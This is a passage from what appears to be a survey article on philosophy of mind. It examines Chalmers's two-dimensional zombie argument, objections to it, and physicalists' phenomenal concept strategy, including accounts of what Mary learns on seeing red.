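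The third step needs more argument, because a sentence can be true in a world taken as actual without being possible in the ordinary sense. "Water is not H2O" is an example, because what "water" picks out depends on which world is actual. "*P* and not-*Q*" could be another only if something in *P* or *Q* were like "water" in this respect. The words for experience in *Q* seem not to be, because, as Kripke said, whatever feels like pain is pain. Chalmers at first held that the argument would work even if they were, but later called that remark "a little quick" in *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem* (2013). The argument requires that truths about experience either use words that pick out the same thing whichever world is actual and whichever world we are describing, or be deducible from truths that use such words.

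Descartes's argument fails on the same analysis. It is conceivable that I am not my body, so by the linking principle some possible world makes this true when taken as actual. But Descartes needed the ordinary kind of possibility, which requires a world that makes it true when taken as counterfactual. If I am in fact my body, there is no such world, because "I" picks out that body when we describe counterfactual worlds, just as "water" picks out H2O. Chalmers, though not a physicalist, sees no straightforward way to repair the argument.

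### The Russellian exception

That leaves the words in *P*. Physicists tell us that mass makes things resist acceleration and attract one another, but not what the property that does this is like in itself. Suppose that "mass" rigidly designates whichever property actually does this. In another world some other property, call it schmass, might have the same effects. If we take that world as actual, we should call schmass "mass", but if we take it as counterfactual, we should say that it contains no mass. So a world with the same physical structure as ours but different underlying properties may make "*P* and not-*Q*" true when taken as actual, although no world with our own underlying properties lacks consciousness. This would require our underlying properties to help produce consciousness in our world and their substitutes not to do so in the other. Bertrand Russell thought that perception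 reveals only the effects of such properties, and science only their relations. According to Russellian monism, they are either simple experiences or something that amounts to experience when combined in the right way.

Chalmers allows that someone might call this view an unusual kind of physicalism, but it has much in common with property dualism. It even leaves room for an identity theory. Grover Maxwell observed in 1978 that "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" might both refer to a hidden property underlying what C-fibres do. Kripke had asked whether pain could differ from how it appears, but not whether C-fibre stimulation could. Most identity theorists would hesitate to accept this version, though, because they wanted to identify pain with something that neuroscience describes, and on this view neuroscience does not describe the hidden property.

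### An advantage over Kripke's version

Kripke thought that when a true identity appears contingent, there is always a possible situation in which someone with exactly our evidence uses the same words and says something false. Chalmers has a counterexample. Suppose someone stipulates that "Bill" rigidly names whatever colour quality is now at the centre of her visual field. Suppose also that this quality is in fact blueness, in the sense of how blue things look. "Bill is blueness" is then necessary, but it appears contingent in the usual way. It is not a priori, because the stipulation alone does not tell her which colour she is seeing. Yet nobody with exactly her evidence could be wrong in saying it, because anyone with that evidence is also experiencing blueness.

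A physicalist could therefore answer Kripke by saying that pain is related to C-fibre stimulation as Bill is to blueness. Both identities would appear contingent even though there is no situation of the kind Kripke demanded. This reply does not work against the two-dimensional argument. "Bill is not blueness" is true when we take as actual a world in which she is seeing red, and her evidence in that world need not be the same. If pain is like Bill, there must also be a possible world that makes "pain is not C-fibre stimulation" true when taken as actual, so the physicalist still faces the third step.

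### Strong necessity

Physicalists who accept the first step but not Russellian monism have to reject the second step. On their view, "if *P* then *Q*" cannot be known a priori, yet it is true in every possible world, even when we take that world as actual. Chalmers calls this a *strong necessity*. "Water is H2O" is a *weak* necessity, because it is false when we take the XYZ world as actual.

The water example cannot help the physicalist, because it depends on the XYZ world being possible. If "if *P* then *Q*" were necessary in the same way as "water is H2O", there would have to be a corresponding possible world with the same physical structure as ours but no experience. That world would either be a genuine zombie world or differ from ours in the properties underlying physics, as Russellian monists suppose.

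There are few uncontroversial examples of strong necessity elsewhere. Some theists hold that an omniscient being exists necessarily, although nobody can prove this a priori. If they are right, "there is an omniscient being" is a strong necessity, since the phrase does not seem to pick out different things depending on which world is actual. Chalmers thinks we should reject this view. Others hold that the laws of nature are necessary. If this means only that nothing could count as mass unless it obeyed the actual laws, there can still be worlds where something else, schmass, obeys different laws, and the necessity is weak. The necessity is strong only if no world has different laws governing anything, and Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this.

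Even if such views are true, they do not obviously help physicalism. A God who existed necessarily would exist in every world where *P* is true, but that would not make God physical. Similarly, a dualist who thinks that the laws of nature are necessary can say that brain states necessarily come with non-physical experiences. Physicalists need a strong necessity that holds because the experience is nothing more than the physical state.

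Chalmers also has a general reason for doubting that there are strong necessities. To describe the reasoning of a scientist who does not yet know the laws of nature, we need a space of worlds that covers every coherent hypothesis. This space, together with the two ways of evaluating sentences in it, can account for everything in Kripke's examples. Someone who believes in strong necessities must add that only some of these worlds are really possible, and that no reasoning could tell us which. Chalmers calls this "modal dualism" and thinks that this narrower kind of possibility explains nothing further. He also argues that it would leave us with no reason to treat conceivability as a guide to possibility at all, since there might then be just one possible world, or 37.

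This argument from economy has some force, but physicalists can also appeal to economy. Chalmers avoids a restriction on possible worlds by accepting either properties absent from physics or a consciousness-related nature behind the properties physics includes. Joseph Levine, to whom Chalmers replies, also denies that the restriction has to be an additional basic fact. If pain is a certain physical state, that identity explains why pain is necessarily that state, because everything is necessarily identical to itself.

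Chalmers answers that if one property could have occurred without the other, they were never the same property, so anyone who asserts the identity is already making a claim about what is possible. In his view, a brute identity is no better than a brute necessity. Levine seems right, though, that if the identity holds, the physicalist has no separate fact about possibility to explain. The remaining question is whether anyone is entitled to believe the identity, and no general principle about possible worlds can settle that without assuming that the identity is false.

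### Physicalists who reject the second step

Hill and McLaughlin accept that zombies are conceivable and that the mind-body link, if there is one, is unlike Kripke's examples. Chalmers complains that every intuition about possibility has a psychological cause. He also objects to their claim that sensations and brain states, because we think of them so differently, "would seem contingently connected even if they were necessarily one". He compares this to saying that, given the way people think about numbers, 1 + 1 would seem to be 2 even if it were 3, which may be true but gives us no reason to doubt that 1 + 1 is 2.

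The comparison is a little unfair to Hill and McLaughlin. We have a proof that 1 + 1 is not 3, whereas the only proof offered that pain is not a brain state is the argument they are criticising. If zombies would be conceivable whether or not physicalism was true, their conceivability does not favour either side. Hill and McLaughlin also point out that rebutting other people's counterexamples to the linking principle does not establish it. Chalmers agrees that their position "remains at least formally open", but thinks it has lost most of its support, since most a posteriori physicalists had relied on those counterexamples.

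Loar tries to explain how a strong necessity could arise. Someone may recognise a certain kind of cactus by sight without knowing that it is the kind a botanist describes in technical terms. The two people have different concepts, and neither could work out a priori that both concepts are of the same kind. Loar thinks that our concepts of experiences are also recognitional but that, unlike the cactus concept, they do not pick out an experience by way of some further, contingent feature of it.

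Chalmers objects that these two claims are in tension. The person who recognises the cactus picks it out as whatever causes a certain visual experience, which is how her concept comes to apply to the same kind as the botanist's. Loar removes that contingent feature but still expects the two concepts to apply to the same thing. Chalmers says that in every other case where two concepts have no a priori link and neither picks out its referent through a contingent feature, they refer to different things.

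This shows that the cactus does not explain what Loar wanted it to explain, but it doesn't show that his view is false. According to *The two-dimensional argument against materialism and its semantic premise*, the most influential criticism of the linking principle is that it depends on the unjustified assumption that a necessary truth can be a posteriori only if at least one of the concepts involved refers by way of something contingent. All of Kripke's examples fit that assumption. But Loar has said why experience should be an exception, so listing more examples that have nothing to do with experience cannot refute him.

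Philip Goff and David Papineau attack the second step on different grounds. They suggest that some concepts are "radically opaque", meaning that a person can have one without knowing anything substantive a priori about what it refers to. Chalmers admits that the argument would fail if there were such concepts, in the sense he spells out, because their primary intensions over possible worlds would be undefined. He replies that anyone who has the concept of an experience is in a position to know which experience it is a concept of. Goff himself has argued in other work that concepts of experience are not opaque.

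One of Stephen Yablo's two objections is that people who conceive of zombies may not be conceiving of a *world* at all. Chalmers is happy to call what they conceive of a "scenario" instead. We still need something world-like to make sense of reasoning and fiction about zombies. The dispute is then, as before, about whether every coherent scenario has a matching possible world.

Yablo's other objection is harder to answer. It seems conceivable that there is a God who exists necessarily, and also conceivable that there is not. By the linking principle, both are possible. But in S5, the usual logic of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The first possibility therefore implies that God exists necessarily, which rules out the second, so the linking principle leads to a contradiction.

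Chalmers denies that a necessarily existing God is ideally conceivable. To conceive of one, he says, we would have to conceive that a godless world is conceivable but impossible, and so that the linking principle is false. He believes that the principle is true a priori, and hence that nobody can coherently conceive of its being false. This reply is consistent but will not persuade anyone undecided about the principle. Chalmers counts cases like this among the most serious challenges. His fallback is to restrict the principle to claims that do not themselves concern what is possible or necessary. The argument would survive this restriction, because "*P* and not-*Q*" does not concern possibility or necessity. Yablo therefore gives a reason to doubt the unrestricted principle, but not this application of it.

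### Soames's rejection of the semantics

In *Ambitious Two-Dimensionalism*, Soames argues that two-dimensional semantics attempts to revive the view Kripke refuted, that names and words like "water" refer by means of descriptions. He does not discuss consciousness, but if he is right, there may be no primary intensions, in which case the second and third steps would not make sense.

One of Soames's arguments concerns reports of what people believe. Suppose that "believes that Hesperus is a planet" reported an attitude to the sentence's primary intension, and that this intension came from a description such as "the body seen there in the evening". Then, when we talked about a situation in which Mars was the body seen there, we would be attributing a belief about Mars. In fact, we would still be talking about Venus. Soames also argues that competent speakers need not have any such description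 in mind. A descriptivist may propose "the thing referred to by those uses of the name from which mine inherits its reference". That description picks out the right thing, but it cannot give the name its reference, because it presupposes that the name has already inherited one.

These are good objections to a theory of meaning, but Chalmers says he does not need one. He needs only that, for any sentence and any world, there is an answer to whether we should accept the sentence if we came to believe our world was like that. For "water" and the XYZ world there clearly is one. It does not matter whether speakers have a description in mind, or whether the answer is part of what the word means.

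Soames has a further argument that comes closer to the second step. He holds up a briefcase made of cow leather and assumes that it could not have been made of anything else. Someone who does not know what it is made of wonders whether it is vinyl. A two-dimensionalist who admits only possible worlds has to represent this with a world in which Soames is holding a *different* briefcase, made of vinyl. But the person is wondering about the briefcase they can both see. Soames concludes that we should admit ways for the world to be that are impossible but that nobody can rule out a priori.

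If there are such ways for the world to be, an a posteriori physicalist can say that a zombie world is one of them. But the briefcase is not a counterexample to the linking principle. There is a possible world in which the briefcase in Soames's hand is vinyl, and if we took that world as actual, we would say "this briefcase is vinyl". The principle requires only that such a world exist, whether or not anyone was thinking of it. Soames describes a framework in which the second step could fail, but gives no example in which it does.

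### The comparison with "now"

Jenann Ismael and John Perry challenge the third step instead. A person might know every objective fact about the world and still not know that it is eight o'clock *now*, but nobody infers from this that its being eight o'clock now is an extra ingredient of reality. To take a world as actual, one has to specify a person and a time in it, which Chalmers calls the world's centre. "*P* and it is not eight o'clock now" is true in a world exactly like ours except that its centre is at a different time. Perhaps a world that makes "*P* and not-*Q*" true also differs from ours only in its centre.

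Chalmers answers by adding to *P* the information about who the thinker is and what time it is. This settles what time it is now, but it remains conceivable that someone else is a zombie. Ignorance about "now" also disappears from an outside point of view. A historian who knows all the physical facts about a past night knows whether it was three in the morning at some point during it, but might have no idea what it was like for Mary to see red. This seems a sufficient answer for ordinary words like "I" and "now", so a physicalist would have to hold that concepts of experience are indexical in some way of their own.

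### Letting the world decide what "consciousness" refers to

David Braddon-Mitchell, John Hawthorne and Robert Stalnaker independently proposed that "consciousness" has a conditional meaning. The word refers to a suitable non-physical property if our world contains one, and to a suitable physical property if our world is purely physical. Nobody can tell a priori which kind of world this is, so it is conceivable that dualism is true and therefore that zombies are possible. But if our world is in fact purely physical, zombies are impossible.

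Chalmers points out that this concerns whether it is conceivable that zombies are *possible*, whereas the first step says that zombies are *conceivable*, meaning that nobody can rule out a priori that our own world is one where *P* is true and *Q* is false. Hawthorne and Stalnaker do not discuss that claim, so they do not undermine any step of the argument. Braddon-Mitchell rejects the first step and thinks people mistake the first sort of conceivability for the second. Senior (2022), in *Two-Dimensional Modal Semantics and the Zombie Intuition*, traces this use of two-dimensional semantics against the zombie intuition to Braddon-Mitchell's "Qualia and Analytic Conditionals" (2003).

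Braddon-Mitchell supports his proposal by imagining an infallible oracle who announces that the world is purely physical. We would then conclude that consciousness is physical, not that nobody is conscious. He takes this to show that "if the world is purely physical in such-and-such a way, there is consciousness" is part of what the word "consciousness" means. Torin Alter's simpler explanation, which Chalmers accepts, is that we are more certain that we are conscious than we are of any theory about consciousness. That certainty comes from having experiences, so the conclusion we would draw from the oracle's announcement is partly a posteriori and is little evidence about the meaning of the word.

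The proposal would in any case be awkward for a posteriori physicalists to adopt. If it is part of the meaning of "consciousness" that a purely physical world like ours contains it, then an ideal reasoner who knew *P*, and knew that there was nothing else, could deduce that there is consciousness, which is what a priori physicalism claims.

### Parallel arguments against dualism

If zombies are possible, a zombie philosopher could also argue that physicalism is false, even though it is true in the zombie's world. Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, possibility, and the mind-body problem*, argues that since the zombie's argument has a false conclusion, it must have a false premise, and that the corresponding premise of the original argument is also false. In her view, the false premise is that conceivability implies possibility.

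Chalmers replies that a zombie's version of his argument fails for a reason that does not apply to ours. The argument tacitly assumes that *Q* is true, for example that someone is conscious, and Chalmers thinks that a zombie who says "someone is conscious" says something false. Whether he is right depends on what a zombie's words refer to. Shoemaker suggested that a zombie's word "pain" would refer to the physical state that regularly causes it to use the word, so what it says would often be true. Chalmers rejects this because he thinks concepts of experience do not refer to things as the causes of anything. A physicalist need not agree with Chalmers, but Balog's argument requires the dualist to agree with Shoemaker, and a dualist has no reason to. Balog still maintains in her 2012 paper that she refuted the original argument, but she grants that a modified version escapes the refutation.

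In *Yogis*, Alter, Howell and Kind examine another reply, from Balog. She imagines yogis, conscious people who can refer directly to their own brain states even when those states do not feel like anything. A yogi might be unable to deduce from *P* that she is in the state she is referring to, although the state is plainly physical. This would seem to be a strong necessity that has nothing to do with experience. A dualist can answer that the yogi picks out the state by a contingent feature, as whatever is prompting her judgement. The example works only if the yogi's reference is as direct as our reference to pain is supposed to be, and it is hard to be sure that we can conceive of such direct reference to a state that does not feel like anything.

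Keith Frankish uses Chalmers's own approach to argue for physicalism. *The anti-zombie argument for physicalism* defines a *bare microphysical duplicate* of a thing as one that copies all of its microphysical aspects and no others. Zombies are bare duplicates of us that lack consciousness. Their counterparts, *anti-zombies*, introduced in Frankish's *The anti-zombie argument* (2007), are bare duplicates of us that are conscious. If anti-zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then there is a possible world where microphysical features suffice for consciousness. But if they suffice in one world, they suffice in every world, including ours, and so physicalism is true. Brown's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism* argues similarly that we have equally compelling reasons to think dualism false. Philosophers were still debating this kind of argument in 2025.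 Part of its appeal is that it accepts the dualists' two-dimensional framework and linking principle and uses both to argue against dualism.

Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, so anyone who keeps the second step must hold that at least one of them is inconceivable. Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon had made much the same point by putting physicalism in the place of Yablo's God: if it is conceivable that *P* necessitates *Q*, then, by the linking principle and S5, *P* does necessitate *Q*. Chalmers answers as he answered Yablo. Physicalism may be conceivable at first glance, but he doubts that it is conceivable in any stronger sense, since many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He adds that this difficulty is not obvious enough to serve as a premise against physicalism, and that its supposed absence cannot serve as a premise for it.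 Sepetyi (2019), in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*, defends Chalmers against Frankish.

The two cases do seem to differ. To conceive of a zombie, we think of the physical facts and leave experience out. We can just as easily include experience, but a dualist can do that too, and has then conceived of an ordinary person. To conceive of an anti-zombie, we have to add that the experience is nothing over and above the physics, which is a claim about what the physics necessitates. If Chalmers restricts his principle to claims that do not concern necessity, it can cover zombies but not anti-zombies. The restriction avoids a contradiction in the second step, but Frankish's opponents still need a reason to believe the restricted principle beyond its agreement with examples that physicalists like Loar already regard as different in kind.

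## Phenomenal concepts: two ways of thinking of one state

Water and heat fit Chalmers's linking principle, so physicalists who reject it need a reason to expect experience to be an exception. Since about 1990, many of them have looked for that reason in the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. A *phenomenal concept* is a concept of an experience that a person gains by having the experience and applies by introspection, as when someone notices a familiar ache and thinks "that again". These physicalists propose that we can think of a single brain state in two ways, by describing it as a neuroscientist would and by feeling it, and that no amount of reasoning leads from one to the other.

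Daniel Stoljar named this the *phenomenal concept strategy* in 2005. According to Planer's *Conceptual Independence, Cartesian Intuitions, and Co-reference* (2008), its main attraction is that physicalists can take the intuitions behind dualism at face value without becoming dualists. Chalmers's *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006) lists three conditions for its success: people must have concepts with some special feature, the feature must explain why *Q* does not follow from *P* by reasoning, and physics must be able to explain how people come to have the feature. If these conditions were met, physicalists could explain why they are still unable to say why pain feels as it does.

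### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, which appeared in 1982, is the case that every such theory has to explain. When Mary leaves her black and white room and sees something red for the first time, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson drew a dualist conclusion:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact about colour vision that she did not know.
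3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Jackson later changed his mind and became an a priori physicalist. Physicalists who thought that "seeing red" just means being in whatever state plays a certain causal role had to reject the second premise. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, points out that Mary could have had every concept of that kind while still in the room, so she would have had nothing left to learn. He thinks she clearly did lack something.

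A posteriori physicalists say that Mary lacked a concept. On this view, as Levin describes it in *What is a Phenomenal Concept?*, she gains new concepts for neural or functional properties that she had already studied under other descriptions. Whether she also learns a new fact depends on how we count facts. If "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" state two facts, then Mary learns a new fact, but this does not require the world to contain anything her physics left out.

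Papineau changes the story to show that the concept is new. In his version, the first coloured thing Mary sees is a piece of paper, and nobody tells her which colour it is. She can still think about the experience afterwards and wonder whether it was the experience of seeing red. She can't be thinking of it with a concept she had in the room, because she doesn't know which of those concepts applies.

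### Loar's account

A new concept does not help the physicalist if it also involves a new property. Polcyn (2007) uses alcohol as an example in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*. You might know that a bottle contains CH3CH2OH without knowing that it contains alcohol. When you find out, you also learn that the contents are what makes beer and wine intoxicating. If Mary's discovery is like this, her new concept presents a brain state by way of a further property, such as how the state feels. A dualist will then say that this property was missing from her physics.

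Brian Loar avoids this by denying that phenomenal concepts work by way of any further property. His account, in Polcyn's reconstruction, goes roughly like this:

1. Some concepts are *recognitional*, like that of the cactus known only by sight, and let people classify things without a theory about the kind.
2. The concept of a cramp is recognitional. It picks out a muscle contraction by a characteristic feeling, and since the contraction might not have caused that feeling, the feeling is a contingent reference-fixer.
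3. A phenomenal concept is a recognitional concept of the feeling itself, so it refers directly, with no such reference-fixer.
4. A concept from neuroscience can refer directly to a brain state, by describing what that state consists in.
5. The phenomenal concept and the neuroscientific concept may refer to the same property. A person uses one to recognise a feeling and the other to reason with a theory, and neither ability reveals that the two concepts refer to the same thing.

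Before her release, Mary knows the brain state through theory. Afterwards she can also recognise it by being in it. She gains a second concept, but both concepts refer to the same property.

A *mode of presentation* is a way in which a concept presents what it refers to. Loar thinks his opponents find it natural to demand a contingent mode of presentation because they expect that, if two concepts both present a thing as it is in itself, anyone who has both should be able to see that they present the same thing. The case of solidity encourages this expectation. Someone who knows that the molecules in an object are fixed in place can work out that it is solid, because solid objects are those disposed to keep their shape and volume, and we can deduce how an object behaves from facts about its molecules. Loar thinks the concept of an ache is not a concept of how anything behaves, so we should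 not expect a similar deduction.

Polcyn objects that Loar describes a difference in how we use the two concepts without showing that this is the only difference between them. The concepts might also present different properties. Polcyn also finds it hard to understand how two concepts could each present the essential nature of the same property when only observation could tell us that the property is the same.

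Loar can accept the first objection, because Jackson claimed to prove that Mary's physics left something out, and to block the proof Loar needs only a consistent account on which it didn't. The second objection is more troubling. Once we know how Venus moves, we can see how it could be both Hesperus and Phosphorus. Loar explains why we would fail to notice that pain is a brain state if it were one, but he offers nothing comparable to show how it could be one.

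### How this answers Kripke

Kripke challenged physicalists to explain why pain and C-fibre stimulation seem separable, without using the explanation that works for heat. Loar can accept that whatever feels like pain is pain. Like Hill, he can say that the two seem separable because we can apply one concept and withhold the other without contradicting ourselves, so we need not be misdescribing a situation that really is possible. This explanation does not depend on mental images, as the one in Nagel's footnote does, so it also covers someone who conceives of a zombie without picturing anything.

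Papineau thinks physicalists need to say more. An account like Loar's explains why the identity of pain with a brain state is *a posteriori*, but Kripke's objection was that the identity seems *contingent*, meaning that it is true but could have been false. He didn't object to its being a posteriori, since he accepted that "Cicero is Tully" is both a posteriori and necessary.

Papineau replies that the identity of pain with a brain state does not seem contingent, because it does not seem true. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two men will think that one could have existed without the other. His mistake about who was who explains this, so we don't have to find a possible world that he is misdescribing. In Papineau's view, zombies seem possible for the same sort of reason. Pain strikes us as something other than a brain state in the *actual* world, so we think that either could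 occur without the other.

This may well be a better description of what people find compelling about zombies than Kripke's own. But someone who learns that Cicero was Tully stops feeling that they were two men, whereas the impression that pain is something extra persists, as Papineau admits, even in convinced physicalists like him. He thinks it persists because thinking about pain in the phenomenal way involves a version of the pain, while thinking about neurons does not. Shea argues that existing psychological data undermine the claim that using the two kinds of concept feels different.

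Papineau also uses the presence of the experience in the thought to explain why phenomenal concepts don't behave like "water" in the two-dimensional framework. "Pain" seems unable to refer to anything but pain, whatever we discover, and opponents conclude that anyone who has the concept must already know what pain essentially is. Papineau replies that if we think of pain by using a pain, the concept could hardly have referred to anything else, even if we know nothing about pain's physical nature.

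### Pointing to a state and quoting it

Other theories of phenomenal concepts explain Mary's discovery differently from Loar's. Perry (2001), in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, treats it as a problem about recognition. He and others have developed an *indexical* account, on which a phenomenal concept works like "here" or "now". On this account, Mary knows everything about a certain brain state, and when she enters it she can think "I am in *this* state". She learns where she stands in relation to facts that she already knew.

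Chalmers objects that other people can be just as ignorant of what it is like for Mary. He also argues that Mary's new concept does more than point to her state. When she attends to her experience, she can learn that *this* state is *such-and-such*, where "this" points to whatever state she is in and "such-and-such" expresses what she finds it to be like. That is informative, whereas "this state is this state" is not.

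A defender could reply that pointing twice can also be informative. If you see the bow of a long ship through one window and the stern through another, it may be news to you that this ship is that ship. But this is news only because you picked out the ship by two different parts, and the physicalist does not want Mary to pick out her experience by some further feature.

Papineau has a different objection, that "this" and "now" refer to different things on different occasions, while a phenomenal concept keeps the same reference. Mary can use hers to recall the experience next week, recognise it when it recurs, and store what she learns about it.

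Papineau earlier proposed a *quotational* account, and Ned Block defended a similar one. Just as we can talk about a word by putting it between quotation marks, a phenomenal concept on this account has the form "the experience: —", with an actual experience or an imagined version of it filling the blank. Mary could not have had the concept in her room, because she had never seen red and could not imagine it, so she had nothing to put in the blank. On the indexical account, she could always think "this state", and only the state itself is new.

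Papineau has since found two faults with the quotational account. First, Mary can surely think, correctly, "I am not having that experience now, or imagining it", but this thought would always be false if the concept always contained the experience or an imagined version of it. Second, the formula relies on a general notion of "experience". If Mary gets that notion by abstracting from particular experiences, she must already be able to think about them, which is what the formula was supposed to explain. If she gets it from everyday psychology, it will probably imply that experiences affect behaviour, which would make it self-contradictory to say that some experience had no effects. Papineau thinks that claim may be false but is not self-contradictory.

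In his revised account, phenomenal concepts are a special use of the concepts involved in perception. When you look closely at a bird in your garden, your visual system stores a template, which becomes active again when you see the bird again or imagine it. You can use the template to think about that individual bird, its species, or your experience of seeing it. Which one you are thinking about depends on what sort of information you attach to the template. If you note that the bird has a missing claw, you won't expect that of other birds of its species, so you are thinking about the individual. If you note that the thing stops when you close your eyes and goes fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking about the experience.

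Mary has to see red to know what seeing it is like because humans, as a matter of biology, are not born with the template for that experience. A creature born with the template could know what seeing red is like without leaving the room. Once Mary has the template, she can also copy what she knows about the experience into a mental file that involves no sensation, which lets her correctly think that she is neither having nor imagining the experience.

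### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers asks the same question of all these accounts, which is whether a zombie would have the special feature too. Let *C* be the claim that we have concepts with that feature, specified so that it does not simply mention experience. He argues:

1. Either we can conceive of *P* without *C*, or we cannot.
2. If we can, then physics does not explain *C*.
3. If we cannot, then *C* does not explain our epistemic situation.
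4. So either physics does not explain *C*, or *C* does not explain our epistemic situation.

To explain something here means to make clear why it holds, given something more basic. A posteriori physicalists usually accept that if we can conceive of the physical facts without *Q*, then physics does not explain *Q* in this sense. The second premise applies the same rule to *C*. The argument does not rely on the claim that whatever is conceivable is possible.

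Suppose, for example, that phenomenal concepts put us in direct contact with our experiences and reveal something of what those experiences are like in themselves. That would explain well what Mary learns. But nobody would predict such contact from the wiring of the brain, and we can conceive of a physical duplicate who lacks it. We would then have failed to explain phenomenal concepts in the same way that we failed to explain experience.

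The third premise concerns zombies that do have *C*. Chalmers uses *epistemic situation* to mean which of our beliefs about consciousness are true, how well justified they are, and whether they are substantial or trivial. He grants for the sake of argument that zombies have beliefs. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and she may learn that she is "in this state now". But she seems to gain nothing like Mary's knowledge of what it is like to see red, because she has no conscious experience. If she has *C* and still does not learn what Mary learns, then *C* cannot explain Mary's knowledge.

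Chalmers supports this by imagining two zombie philosophers. One says that zombies are conscious only in a functional sense, and the other insists that they are conscious in some further sense. The first speaker seems to be right about zombies, but if conscious people had the same argument, Chalmers and the a posteriori physicalist would both side with the second.

Chalmers then applies the dilemma to the quotational account by imagining that we build a system in which an internal state N fills the blank in "that state: —". If we replaced N with another state M that worked in the same way, we would not expect the system to notice any difference in character. It would still know only that it was in "that state". But if Mary experienced green instead of red, she would know something different. We could avoid this problem by stipulating that N is an experience, but then we would be assuming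 what we wanted to explain. Chalmers calls accounts that physics can explain "thin" and accounts that are rich enough to explain what Mary learns "thick". He counts the indexical account and Papineau's as thin, and he counts Loar's as thick because Loar never says how a brain state could present itself to the person who is in it.

Chalmers concludes that phenomenal concepts give us no reason to believe a posteriori physicalism or to reject the arguments against it. He does not claim that his argument refutes the view.

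Papineau denies that Mary and Zombie Mary differ as Chalmers supposes. Zombie Mary would also have to leave her room to acquire her new concept, she would learn something by using it, and zombie philosophers would also feel drawn to dualism. He says the same of imaginary silicon creatures who behave and function as we do but are not conscious. They have some other kind of state, which he and Chalmers call "schmonscious", and their concepts are related to those states just as ours are related to experiences. Chalmers replies that such creatures may be conceivable, but that an ordinary zombie has *nothing* in place of an inner life, not a different kind of inner life. Carruthers and Veillet also defend the strategy against Chalmers in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*.

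Papineau's position is consistent, and he can add that real zombies are impossible. But it implies that a silicon creature with no experience could, on first seeing red, learn just as much as Mary does. That is hard to reconcile with the reason for taking Mary's story seriously, which was that she seems to learn something one can only learn about an experience.

### Balog's reply

Balog agrees with Chalmers that Zombie Mary would not learn what Mary learns. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, accepts nearly all of his dilemma and denies that it matters. On her version of the quotational account, an experience is a literal part of the thought that someone has about it, and the thought refers to that kind of experience because it contains an instance of it. (When we think about other people's pain, or about our own pain last week, the concept depends on these first-person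 uses for its reference.)

According to Balog, we can describe this arrangement in phenomenal or physical terms. In phenomenal terms, the thought contains something that feels a certain way. This explains Mary's knowledge, but we can't deduce it from physics. In physical terms, one neural state contains another, which we can deduce from a complete physics but which doesn't explain what Mary knows. Chalmers is therefore right that no single description both follows from physics and explains Mary's knowledge. But if physicalism is true, both descriptions are of the same physical fact. Chalmers has found another case where we can't deduce the phenomenal description from the physical one, and Balog thinks we should expect this whenever we describe something using phenomenal concepts.

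Chalmers anticipated this kind of reply and called it circular. Physicalists introduced phenomenal concepts to show that our failure to deduce *Q* from *P* is compatible with physicalism. Balog uses phenomenal concepts to explain why we also fail to deduce the facts about phenomenal concepts, and this explanation works only if the second failure is compatible with physicalism too. Balog answers that Chalmers also argues in a circle, because he can treat the second failure as a problem for physicalism only by assuming that such failures show that something is non-physical.

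Balog's reply succeeds without begging the question if it is meant only to answer someone who claims to have *proved* that physicalism is false. She can fairly describe how things would look if physicalism were true and point out that the supposed proof would look just as convincing. She does not have to show that her description is correct.

But Balog also tries to show that the linking principle is false. She says that if it is true, it is true a priori, so it must be false if we can conceive of its being false. She thinks we can, because we can conceive of a purely physical world that contains experience and in which people still find zombies conceivable. This is very close to the claim that anti-zombies are conceivable, which Chalmers denies. It isn't enough for Balog that nobody has found a contradiction in physicalism, since nobody has found one in the idea of a zombie either. An opponent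 has no reason to grant her claim, and here her argument does assume what it has to prove.

Balog largely concedes this. She calls the situation a stalemate, in which each side can answer the other from its own starting point. She finds this puzzling, because one would expect careful thought to settle a claim that is supposed to be a priori. She compares it to Cantor's continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Many mathematicians think the hypothesis must be true or false, although they have no neutral way of deciding which. She thinks only the overall simplicity and explanatory strength of the two views could break the stalemate. Chalmers could accept much of this, since he had said only that physicalists need some other reason for their view.

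### An agent who could work it out

Helen Yetter-Chappell accepts that phenomenal concepts explain why *we* can't deduce *Q* from *P*. But a posteriori physicalists also hold that even an ideal reasoner couldn't. *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* argues that physicalists should reject this second claim, because if physicalism is true, one could design a creature that immediately connects *P* with *Q*.

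She begins with a computer that stores two kinds of file. A *descriptive* file contains a complete description of a possible state of the computer. A *constituted* file contains the state itself, just as, on the quotational account, a phenomenal concept contains an experience. Suppose the computer is in state Δ. It has one file that describes Δ and another that contains Δ. If the states that make up phenomenal concepts are physical, an engineer could add a mechanism that reliably matches the two files.

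She then imagines a conscious person whose brain works this way. As soon as this person thinks about her experience, she judges that it just is a certain physical state. Yetter-Chappell argues that this judgement is a priori knowledge. If so, an ideal reasoner could rule out "*P* and not-*Q*", and zombies are not really conceivable. They only seem conceivable to us because our brains lack the connection.

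A posteriori physicalists will probably object to calling the judgement a priori. If engineers gave someone a built-in brain scanner that made her believe whatever it detected, she might know a great deal about her brain, but she would know it by a kind of observation. Nor is a reliable mechanism for producing true beliefs enough for a priori knowledge. If it were, we could make it a priori that water is H2O by building someone who was born believing it.

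Yetter-Chappell's case is better than either of these. Her agent needs nothing beyond the concepts she is using, because the state is already part of one of them. If having the relevant concepts is enough for a priori knowledge, she may well have it, but if she must also see *why* the claim has to be true, it is not obvious that she does. The mechanism ensures that she matches the files correctly, but she might have no more idea than we do of why this physical state should feel like this.

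If Yetter-Chappell is right, physicalists can no longer rely on the comparison with water, but they can keep physicalism. They would have to become unusual a priori physicalists, who accept that no human being will ever deduce the truths about consciousness from the physical truths. They could also reject the first step of Chalmers's two-dimensional argument and so would no longer need a strong necessity, which seems to outweigh what they lose.

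### Borrowed concepts

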